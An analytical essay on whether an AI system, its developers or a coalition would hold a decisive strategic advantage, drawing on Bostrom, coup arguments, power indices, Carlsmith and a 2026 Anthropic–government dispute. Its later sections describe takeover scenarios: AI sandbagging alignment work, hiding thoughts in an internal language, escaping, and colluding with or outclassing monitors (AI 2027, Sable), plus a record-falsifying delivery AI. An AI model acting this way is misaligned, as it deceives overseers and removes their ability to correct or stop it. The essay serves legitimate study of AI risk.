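# Who Would Hold a Decisive Advantage from Advanced AI: the System, Its Developers, or a Coalition of Both

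## What a decisive strategic advantage is and why its holder is often left unclear

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. The term comes from research on existential risks, which are events that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers in that field use it mostly when discussing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. They usually argue that somebody will build a system that outclasses every human expert, that its abilities will create a lead no rival can close, and that whoever holds that lead will decide what happens to everyone else.

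The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be an AI system acting outside human control, a company or state that directs an AI system, or a coalition of people and AI systems. Many arguments do not specify which, partly because of vocabulary carried over from earlier work.

### The definition and its unit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "decisive strategic advantage" its standard definition in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5 he asks whether one machine intelligence project will get so far ahead of its competitors that it gains "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it" to dominate the world completely. Here "it" refers to the project, which includes scientists, managers, money and computers as well as the system they are building. Later versions of the definition change who holds the advantage without noting the change. One discussion of AI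 risk reproduces the sentence with "an AI" in place of "it". *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, uses "an agent", which could mean a person, a government or a machine.

The entry also makes two qualifications. An advantage depends on its holder's situation, since a technology that would have let someone conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. And domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a dominant party perhaps has to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. Suppose an AI system released a pathogen that killed nearly everyone, and then stopped running because nobody was left to maintain the power stations. No one would have had a decisive strategic advantage in that catastrophe, so an argument that AI could lead to destruction may not have to assume that anyone holds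 one, unlike an argument that AI could lead to control.

Bostrom treats the size of the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage largely as a question of timing. In six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, he found that the leader was roughly one to 60 months ahead of its nearest follower. A lead of that size could be decisive if progress speeds up along the way. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to what he calls the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence in month 12 and has three months to disable the competition before its rival reaches the crossover in month 15.

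The crossover is the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does:

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

Each O stands for optimisation power, roughly the effective design effort that comes from the system, its own project or the rest of the world. The inequality only concerns who does the work, so it doesn't mark the moment when the advantage passes from the people to the machine. A system well past the crossover could still be working for the people who own it.

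### The singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already used the term "singleton" for what such a lead might bring about, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The two concepts are easily confused. A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that its holder could use to set up a singleton but might never use.

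The idea of a singleton is deliberately broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, provided that it coordinates behaviour at the level of world society. He also says that an early and well-designed singleton could avert the danger that a single state, an elite group or an individual obtains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity. Human beings hold the advantage in that passage and use superintelligence as an instrument, while in the friendly machine example the machine holds it, so the same short paper contained both readings from the beginning.

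Later writing still leaves open whether the AI or the people who control it would hold the advantage. *The Singleton Paradox*, a 2023 military article, describes a superior AI that could become a singleton of defence and security activities for whatever nation or group develops and implements it. It is unclear whether the nation or group would command this AI or merely benefit from it. The difference matters a great deal because, on Bostrom's definition, a singleton has an agency at the highest level, which takes orders from nobody. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rests part of its case for the danger of artificial superintelligence on "an agent" that first attains a decisive cognitive and strategic edge and can then make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. The essay is about machines, but this step in its argument applies equally to a president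 with exclusive use of the best AI system.

### From the project to the artificial agent

*Superintelligence* itself is inconsistent about what kind of entity would hold the advantage. Chapter 5 is mainly about projects, and there Bostrom distinguishes the group that engineers a system from the group that controls whether, when and how anyone creates it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to an electorate of about one-tenth of the world's adults. "The project" would therefore have been a poor description of who held power if the Manhattan Project had gained world domination.

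In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. But he places the power more immediately in the system, which might assert itself against the project that created it as well as the rest of the world. In chapter 8, he treats the first superintelligence as the likely holder of the advantage, and its goals determine humanity's future.

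This change depends on an extra premise, that the project fails to control what it has built. He defends that premise through much of the book, so the change is not a mistake. A later argument goes wrong if it combines the advantage from chapter 5 with the catastrophe from chapter 8 but omits the premise that connects them, because it then changes the holder partway through without giving a reason.

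### Whether the holder would use the advantage

Between these passages, Bostrom directly compares the two kinds of holder. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and he suggests that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. This is open to doubt, because the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany, and a handful of bombs might not have defeated it. The United States did not try to conquer the world. In 1946 it offered, under the Baruch Plan, to give up its monopoly to an international agency, but Stalin refused. Why would an organisation with such a lead hold back, and would the same reasons restrain an AI?

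Most resources matter less to people and governments the more of them they have. In technical terms, their utility functions are bounded or non-additive. A person will typically not stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets break even on average (0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1), so an agent whose utility rose linearly with its resources would be indifferent to them, and would accept either one if the odds improved slightly. An AI could be such an agent, so it might gamble for control of the world where a government would not.

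Human decision rules are often cautious too. People avoid risk for its own sake, settle for results that are good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the consequences, or act out a social role instead of maximising anything. Uncertainty adds to the caution. Revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to produce what their leaders promised, and this tends to discourage people from taking irreversible, unprecedented steps. In Bostrom's view, an artificial agent need not follow such rules, and a superintelligent one might see the likely results of a takeover more clearly.

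Internal coordination is a different kind of obstacle because it arises even among ruthless people. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Every member can see this coming, so each has some reason to uphold the existing norms. An AI system that is a single unified agent would not have this problem, but a large number of systems with separate aims might.

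The last reason the holder is left unclear is that the harm done by using a decisive advantage depends on the size of the lead and hardly at all on who has it. Bostrom says that conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkably large moral, economic, political and human harm. But in another of his examples, a nation is so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

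*Superintelligent takeover*, an article for business readers in Dialogue Review, asks them to imagine the United States of the 1940s as a superintelligent artificial system. It puts the comparison more strongly than Bostrom's book does, reporting his view as being that many of the restraining factors fail to apply to such systems. The book says only that the restraints involving goals and decision rules "need not" apply. An AI could therefore have bounded goals or firm prohibitions, and much of alignment research is about whether developers can build such a system.

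The comparison is also between an ordinary human organisation and a superintelligent agent, which leaves out the agent's more pressing rival, a human organisation with a superintelligence at its disposal. Such an organisation could get better forecasts and so face less uncertainty, and its lead would make conquest easier. It might also avoid some of the coordination problem if AI systems could do the work that once required fellow conspirators. The remaining restraint would mostly be the character of the people in charge. Bostrom concludes that a future "power with superintelligence" and a sufficiently large advantage would be more likely to form a singleton, and this wording could describe a government as well as a machine.

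### Principals, alignment and misalignment

Identifying which candidate an argument is about requires three terms. An AI system's principal is the person or body it acts for. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, and misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

Suppose a freight company builds an AI system to run its deliveries and tells it to reduce delays. The company is the principal. If the system finds better routes for the lorries, it is doing what the company wants and is intent-aligned. But suppose the company trained the system by scoring it on the delays that drivers reported, and the system now falsifies the arrival records. It is then misaligned, because it pursues good-looking records instead of the punctual deliveries its developers wanted. Now suppose that the managers order an intent-aligned version to break into a competitor's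 booking software and scramble the schedule. If it obeys, it is still intent-aligned, and the principal is the cause of the harm to the competitor.

The possible holders become clearer if the stakes are world domination instead of parcels. From here on, "holder" means the party whose aims determine how the advantage is used and whom the other parties can neither stop nor replace. If the falsifying system were powerful enough to keep its managers from correcting it, the system would be the holder. If the obedient system were equally powerful, the holder would be whoever gave it orders. A coalition would hold the advantage if people and AI systems each contributed something the others could not do without, and decided together how to use the advantage. The next section turns this definition into four questions to ask about a given scenario.

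Naming the company as the holder can still be too imprecise. Bostrom distinguishes two ways an AI project can fail its sponsor. One is that the developers may not serve the sponsor, which is an old problem with familiar remedies such as background checks and audits. The other is that the system may not serve the project, which is a new problem. A firm could solve the new problem and still have the old one if a few insiders trained a perfectly obedient system to obey only them.

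### Two arguments that part at the second step

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the contrast explicit in April 2025, in work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power, relying on AI instead of human supporters. They set two three-step arguments side by side.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
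| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the small group |

The first steps of the two arguments are identical. By superhuman AI, the three researchers mean systems that surpass top human experts in the fields most useful for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Evidence that AI is getting better in these fields supports both arguments equally, so it is no reason to believe one over the other. The third steps describe much the same event but differ in who benefits, which follows from step 2.

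The two arguments therefore differ only in their second step. The takeover argument requires that training has left the system with aims nobody intended, and that these aims lead it to seek power. The coup argument requires that a few people can direct the most capable AI and that nobody else is in a position to check them. It also requires that the AI reliably obey those few, since otherwise they would not control it. Success in alignment would therefore undercut the takeover argument but not the coup argument. Conversely, a company could divide authority over its AI among many people and still build a misaligned system. Both second steps could also be false, because a system could be aligned and answer to a broad and accountable public.

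This separates misalignment arguments from arguments about power concentration, in which most power ends up with very few people. An argument that goes straight from superhuman AI to somebody's domination of the world omits step 2, which identifies who holds the advantage.

Neither argument, as it stands, shows that anyone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly discuss how a group could seize power in a single country, and dominating the world would be a further step. They think similar dynamics could let a group do that too, and that its best plan might be to seize power first in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and then expand from there. How likely this is depends on how far ahead the country is and what its rivals can still do.

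The second steps are also harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. A system with its own aims might follow orders for as long as its developers could still shut it down. During that time, the people in charge would sincerely report that they controlled it, and an observer watching its behavior would have little reason to disagree.

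## Four questions that show who holds the advantage

In most scenarios where AI makes world domination possible, several parties want different things and depend on one another to some extent. To work out which of them holds the advantage, start by listing every party that could act against the others, and then ask four questions in this order:

1. Whose aims prevail when the parties disagree?
2. Who can stop the others from using the advantage?
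3. Who can replace whom?
4. Who would prevail if the arrangement broke down later?

The first question identifies a candidate. The second and third check whether that candidate depends on anyone else's consent, and the fourth is about how long the answer will stay true.

### Applying the questions

Suppose a laboratory has built an AI system that runs a state's cyber operations so well that it could disable the armed forces of every other country. The president wants to keep this ability in reserve. The laboratory's director wants to use it to force a disarmament treaty on the world. If no one controlled the system, it would use the ability to get more computing power.

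When all three want the same thing, the outcome is the same whoever is in charge, so only a disagreement can show who that is. If the president forbids an operation and it doesn't take place, that suggests the president is in charge, but if it goes ahead because the system hid it from everyone, that suggests the system is. Many scenarios never describe a disagreement, so the reader has to imagine one and work out how it would end.

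The second question is who can veto the use of the advantage. The state's network engineers might be able to disconnect the servers. They couldn't launch an operation themselves, so their aims don't determine how the advantage is used. But as long as they can prevent its use, nobody else holds it alone. The veto has to work in practice, so the engineers would need to notice the problem in time and accept the consequences of acting. If a hostile neighbour would attack as soon as the system went down, the engineers might never dare to disconnect it.

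A veto gives its holder little power if the holder is easy to replace. The president could dismiss engineers who refused an order, as long as other people could do their job. Similarly, the laboratory's influence over the state depends on whether another company could maintain the system. The laboratory may be able to retrain the system or replace it, and the system may be able to keep running without the people who now maintain it.

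The fourth question comes last because these answers can change. Suppose the system spends two years designing automated power stations and data centres, after which the engineers can no longer disconnect it. The president held the advantage at the start, but the system would now win a confrontation. Foreseeing this shift would give the system a reason to cooperate in the meantime and give people a reason to act early.

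If one party comes out ahead on all four questions, it holds the advantage. If several parties can each block the others, cannot find substitutes for one another and decide together what to do, they hold it as a coalition. There may also be no holder. For example, the president, the director and the system might each be able to block the other two but never agree on a plan, leaving the advantage unused. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. Evidence that humans have lost control is therefore not enough to show that an AI has taken it.

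### Owning, commanding and controlling a system

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Owning an AI system, having a copy of it or being entitled to give it orders is not the same as controlling it. They separate the "entity" that sets the goals, which may be a person or an organisation, from the "system" it uses to pursue them. To be in control, the entity must also be able to change its goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to overcome whatever gets in the way, and parts whose goals are compatible.

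A party can legally own an AI without meeting any of these conditions. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers who should own an AI that acts without further human input and that nobody can trace to a creator. If the software is on a server that only one person or firm uses, the article supports making that user the owner. In some other cases, the law could give ownership to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. Under either rule, the owner could be someone who has never given the AI an instruction and doesn't know how to.

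Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. When a principal gives an agent more real authority, the agent shows more initiative but the principal loses some control. A president who must approve a cyber operation within minutes, using a summary that only the AI system could have written, has formal authority but perhaps very little real authority.

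Possession matters because anyone who has enough hardware and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run the model. But the model may not do what they want, and its developer may have no say in how others use it. A 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates both points.

Anthropic supplied a version called Claude Gov to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model after deployment, or see the department's prompts. Its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as a term of the contract that Anthropic had no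 technical means of enforcing. Anthropic therefore lacked both the sensing and the intervention that a control loop requires for the copy the department was using.

The department's control was incomplete too, because Anthropic had already shaped the model in training. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation, as the relevant statute uses the term, by training it not to perform certain tasks. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court relied on the training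 and on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates.

Being able to update a model is weaker evidence of control than having trained it. According to the California court, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before it goes into use. So the developer's influence came mostly before delivery, and the department's came mostly after.

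Officials described the dispute as one about command. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over the military's operational decisions. After the September ruling, MeriTalk reported, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". Both claims concern who has the right to decide, and the four questions show more exactly who holds the advantage.

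When Anthropic and the department disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department didn't get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic lost a customer. Anthropic couldn't stop the department from misusing the copy it had. It could refuse to supply the model without restrictions, but Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel supply. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors to choose from, but it gave itself about six months to replace Anthropic. Neither side was close to world domination, but the same division of powers would still matter a great deal if the model were capable enough to confer it.

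### A worked example with three parties

There is a standard way of putting numbers on how much the members of a group need one another. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) and applied it to legislatures, including the US Congress. Imagine that the parties join a group one at a time. At some point a new arrival turns a losing group into a winning one, and that party is "pivotal". A party's score on the Shapley–Shubik power index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal:

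score = (orders in which the party is pivotal) ÷ n!

Here n is the number of parties, and n! is the number of orders in which they could join. The scores always add up to 1.

The parties in this example are an AI system, a laboratory and a state. A group "wins" if its members could together dominate the world. The laboratory and the state cannot win without the AI. The parties can join in 3! = 6 orders, and the table shows which party is pivotal in each order, depending on how much help the AI needs.

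| Joining order | AI needs both others | AI needs either one | AI needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, laboratory, state | State | Laboratory | AI |
| AI, state, laboratory | Laboratory | State | AI |
| Laboratory, AI, state | State | AI | AI |
| Laboratory, state, AI | AI | AI | AI |
| State, AI, laboratory | Laboratory | AI | AI |
| State, laboratory, AI | AI | AI | AI |
| **AI's score** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
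| **Laboratory's score** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **State's score** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

In the first case the last party to join is always pivotal, so each party scores 1/3. In the second case the AI still can't win alone, but its score doubles because if either the laboratory or the state refuses, it can turn to the other. In the third case the others can't withhold anything the AI needs.

The example is an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a real AI system, laboratory and state would depend on one another. The index also treats every joining order as equally likely, although a laboratory might side with its own government before anyone else. The exact fractions depend on the method too. The Banzhaf index, which counts the winning groups that a party could break by leaving, gives the AI 3/5 in the second case instead of 2/3. The comparison between the cases is the useful part,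 because it shows how much influence a party gains when it can do without one of its partners.

### Whether the AI counts as a party

The index measures how indispensable a party is, not what it wants. In the third case, the AI scores 1 if it is a rebel pursuing its own goals, which would give it the advantage, and also scores 1 if it does everything the president says, which would give the president the advantage.

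An AI that always obeys is not a separate party, because it can't decide to withhold its help. A state's missiles aren't a party for the same reason, even if they are indispensable to its plans. The parties are then the laboratory and the state, and the AI's contribution belongs to whichever of them it obeys.

In the second case, the AI needs either the laboratory or the state. If it always obeys the laboratory, the two can win without the state, and the laboratory's score rises from 1/6 to 1. If it always obeys the state, the state's score rises to 1 instead. In the first case, where domination requires all three, the laboratory and the state would each score 1/2 whichever of them the AI obeyed, because each would still need the other.

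So whether the AI counts as a party is the alignment question. Somebody has to answer it before calculating the index, because the index can't be used to answer it.

Refusals are harder to classify. Suppose an AI system declines a general's order. If the developers trained it to refuse such orders and could reverse that training, their aims have prevailed and they are the party to list. If nobody intended the refusal and nobody can remove it, the AI is acting as a party, at least on that point. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. This suggests people could still override those refusals.

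### Common errors

"The US" and "the lab" each comprise many actors, though they are often mistakenly treated as one. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos. The courts also disagreed with each other. The California court set aside one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld another, made under a broader statute, in September.

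Companies are no more unified. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its own. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief listed on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Dividing an actor into its parts can raise or lower its total score. In the case where domination requires the AI, the laboratory and the state, the state might consist of a president and a legislature. If both must consent, all four parties are indispensable and score 1/4 each, so the state's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the AI's score falls to 1/4. This fits Shapley and Shubik's general rule that a body which is easier to block has a larger share of the total power. If the consent of either is enough, the president and the legislature score only 1/12 each, and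 the AI and the laboratory rise to 5/12 each. An AI system that could choose which branch of government to deal with would be in a much stronger position than one that had to satisfy both.

Another error is to answer these questions for only one date. In March 2026 the Department of War had ordered Claude's removal within 180 days but was still using it. Anthropic was a supplier that the department could not immediately replace at the start of that period, but it was supposed to be dispensable by the end. Legal answers change too. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that in November the government opposed the request. An AI scenario that covers several years of fast technical progress needs new answers for each stage, not just the answer that the laboratory could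 shut the system down on the day of its release.

People also infer control from past obedience, which is weak evidence if the parties haven't yet disagreed. The department used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for months without treating the restrictions as a security risk, and even gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. But it hadn't yet asked Anthropic to remove them, so that period is little evidence of who would prevail in a disagreement.

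The inference is weaker still for an AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developers' objectives is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures might also contain an unaligned system. A misaligned system could therefore obey perfectly until those measures stopped working.

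Better evidence would come from ordering the system to do something it had reason to resist, such as shutting down or accepting new goals, when resistance could succeed. Researchers can approximate this in artificial settings, but Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real deployment. They add that, for the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to get such results responsibly. A fully realistic test of whether people could stop a system from taking over would have to give it a real chance to take over.

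## The case that the AI system itself would hold the advantage

Ownership of a superintelligent AI matters much less if the owner can't control it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post about the founding of OpenAI, treated "who controls the AIs" as the main worry only if AI improves slowly and people can keep adjusting it. In a "hard takeoff", where AI suddenly passes human ability, people might never get the chance to make those adjustments.

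The argument that the system itself would hold the advantage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system becomes able to overpower human opposition.
2. Its goals differ from those its developers intended, in a way that leads it to seek power.
3. Its developers can no longer correct it, whether by stopping, retraining or replacing it.
4. The advantage therefore belongs to the system, although the developers still own it.

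Premise 1 establishes only that there is an advantage to hold, since a perfectly obedient system could also satisfy it. Premise 2 makes the AI a separate party, because its aims will sooner or later differ from its developers' aims. Premise 3 determines whose aims then prevail, which is the first of the four questions. It also bears on the second and third questions, about vetoes and replacement.

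Premise 3 is too weak, though, because it covers only the developers, while the four questions apply to every party. If a laboratory lost control of its system but the army could still cut the power, or a rival's AI could still defeat it, the system wouldn't have a decisive advantage. The premise has to be that nobody can stop or replace the system.

The fourth question, about what happens later, also requires the premises to be true at the same time and to stay true. For example, a copy that escaped onto rented servers might be impossible to correct but too weak to overpower anyone.

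### When a takeover would be worth attempting

Premise 2 requires more than unintended goals, because a system can have such goals and still have no reason to take over the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described the conditions under which an AI would rationally attempt a takeover. He considers systems that choose a plan partly because they expect it to lead to takeover, and that judge their chances reasonably well.

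Some of his conditions concern how the system works. It has to be able to make plans, act on them and carry them through. It also has to know enough about the world to notice plans that involve taking over. Other conditions concern its goals. The system must care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and help bring that outcome about. If its task is to fetch coffee within five minutes, a takeover is no use to it unless it can take over the world in that time.

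Carlsmith expects developers to build in most of these properties deliberately, because they want AI that can run a company or carry out a scientific experiment. He finds the case weaker on how far ahead an AI will care about. Training an AI to make money over the next year gives it reason to care about roughly a year, whereas writers on AI risk often assume it will care about the whole future. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes similar exceptions to the drive for control for agents that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future.

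The remaining condition is that the system's incentives favour a takeover. Carlsmith lists five factors, and a simple way to combine them is:

p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > B

Here p is the chance that the takeover succeeds, S is how much the system values success, and F is how it values a failed attempt. C is how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. B is the value of its best alternative to a takeover. Carlsmith doesn't assume the factors add up this neatly, but the inequality shows how they trade off.

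Suppose that S is 100, F is 0 and B is 60 on an arbitrary scale. A system with no objection to the methods (C = 0) should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If training has given it an aversion to deceit worth 35 points, the chance must be above 95 per cent. If the aversion is worth more than 40 points, the system should not attempt a takeover even if success is certain.

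If takeover is so easy that success is nearly certain, the risk of failure hardly matters, and even a slight preference for success can be enough to make an AI attempt it. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. It gains almost nothing from this, but that is enough because it also gives up almost nothing. Easy takeover also makes aversions, such as an aversion to lying, less useful to the developers, because a system with many routes to power can choose one that it doesn't consider lying.

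The traditional argument is persuasive largely because it assumes an extreme version of premise 1. If takeover is difficult, developers can discourage an attempt by improving security, strengthening the system's aversions or offering it a more attractive alternative, even if they never get its goals quite right. But a system discouraged in this way may still be misaligned and waiting for its chances to improve.

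### What people would lose

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) explains why AI systems gaining enormous power doesn't directly imply that people lose it. The paper separates power-to, the ability to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do things they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, but this is a claim about power-to. An argument that infers human powerlessness directly from this claim confuses power-to with power-over.

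Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over them.
- **Incapacitation:** they lose the ability to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to an AI holding a decisive strategic advantage. It doesn't always come with the others, so how badly people are doing is a poor guide to who holds the advantage. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Conversely, a dictator with an obedient AI could make life miserable for everyone else without disenfranchising humanity in this sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation.

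He also notes that, on some accounts, a party can dominate others without exercising its power over them. A decisive advantage is likewise a capacity, so an AI could hold one over a contented population it had never harmed.

Bales considers two reasons an AI might turn such power against people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Both apply only within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the AI is strong enough to control people but still needs their labour or has something to fear from them. AI might pass through this zone as it gradually improves, or the zone might not exist. Even within it, trade could be safer for the AI than force, because people would fight back and might have AI systems of their own.

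A system above the zone could still do great harm by taking resources that people need, depending on its goals. For example, a system whose goal was to produce as much as possible of something, everywhere and forever, could use up farmland even if its goal had nothing to do with the farmers.

Bales lists ten claims on which the case for human disempowerment relies. These include the claims that some AI systems will have unlimited goals, that people will voluntarily give such systems substantial power, and that force will serve the systems better than cooperation. Severe disempowerment doesn't require all ten, and wouldn't be certain even if all ten were true. Bales considers the existing evidence speculative and the question unsettled.

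### Yudkowsky and Soares on why no developer could hold it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) are far more confident in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they regard losing control as the default result of building superhuman AI. Their claim covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". It is conditional on the builders using something close to current techniques under something like present conditions, as a sympathetic reviewer explains in *Book Review*.

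If they are right, the developer's character makes no difference. A tyrant who wanted to rule the world and a charity that wanted to cure diseases would both end up with a system pursuing neither aim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He described a future in which a handful of AI minds decide almost everything, and said nobody can currently choose those minds' values because the alignment problem is unsolved.

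Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to the hardest space missions. Adler explains in a review of their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft enters its atmosphere, when it may be too late to fix a mistake. Developers face a similar problem if they can safely test only systems that are too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI problem is harder, because space engineers at least have precise methods for reaching unfamiliar places.

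Their book tells the story of an AI called Sable. As The Spectator recounts it, Sable thinks in an internal language that hides its thoughts from its engineers, escapes, recruits human helpers and eventually destroys humanity. In terms of the four questions, the engineers start with a veto but don't know there is anything to veto. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the book presents the story as only one example of how a disaster might happen.

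On this view, a lead over competitors is worth nothing to the company that has it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the competition between AI companies a "suicide race" in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website. They add that even a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and feels forced to continue because others will, should be begging world leaders to end the race.

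If nobody can yet direct a superintelligence, the developers probably wouldn't hold the advantage. But that wouldn't show that an AI would win, or that everyone would die. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first question corresponds to premise 2 and the second to premise 1. The third affects all the premises, because people might develop better methods of control or stronger defences in the meantime.

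### How a company loses control in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine the transfer of power month by month. They based their scenario on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind. In the "race" ending, one of two, the AIs escape human control.

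By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's Spec describes how its models should behave. But in training, OpenBrain mostly rewarded Agent-4 for completing difficult tasks, and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 has learned to pursue research and influence, and to treat the Spec much as a chief executive might treat tiresome regulations. It also runs the company's cybersecurity.

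An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a memo about their concerns. Colleagues reply that such probes give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 is "probably controlled", because Agent-3 monitors it in secure data centres. A committee of company and government representatives must decide what to do.

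| Date in the race ending | Whose aims prevail | Whether people could stop the AI | What those in charge believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee's: it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Yes | Some quick fixes have dealt with the risk |
| November 2027 | Agent-4's: it designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 | Yes, but the monitoring models are outclassed or colluding | Things are probably fine, and America can now beat China |
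| December 2027 | Increasingly Agent-5's | Probably, by pulling the plug | Agent-5 is the best employee they have ever had |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5's | No: it needs permission for major decisions, but almost always gets it | Agent-5's advice is worth following |
| Late 2029 | Those of Consensus-1, a joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs | No | A treaty has ended the arms race |

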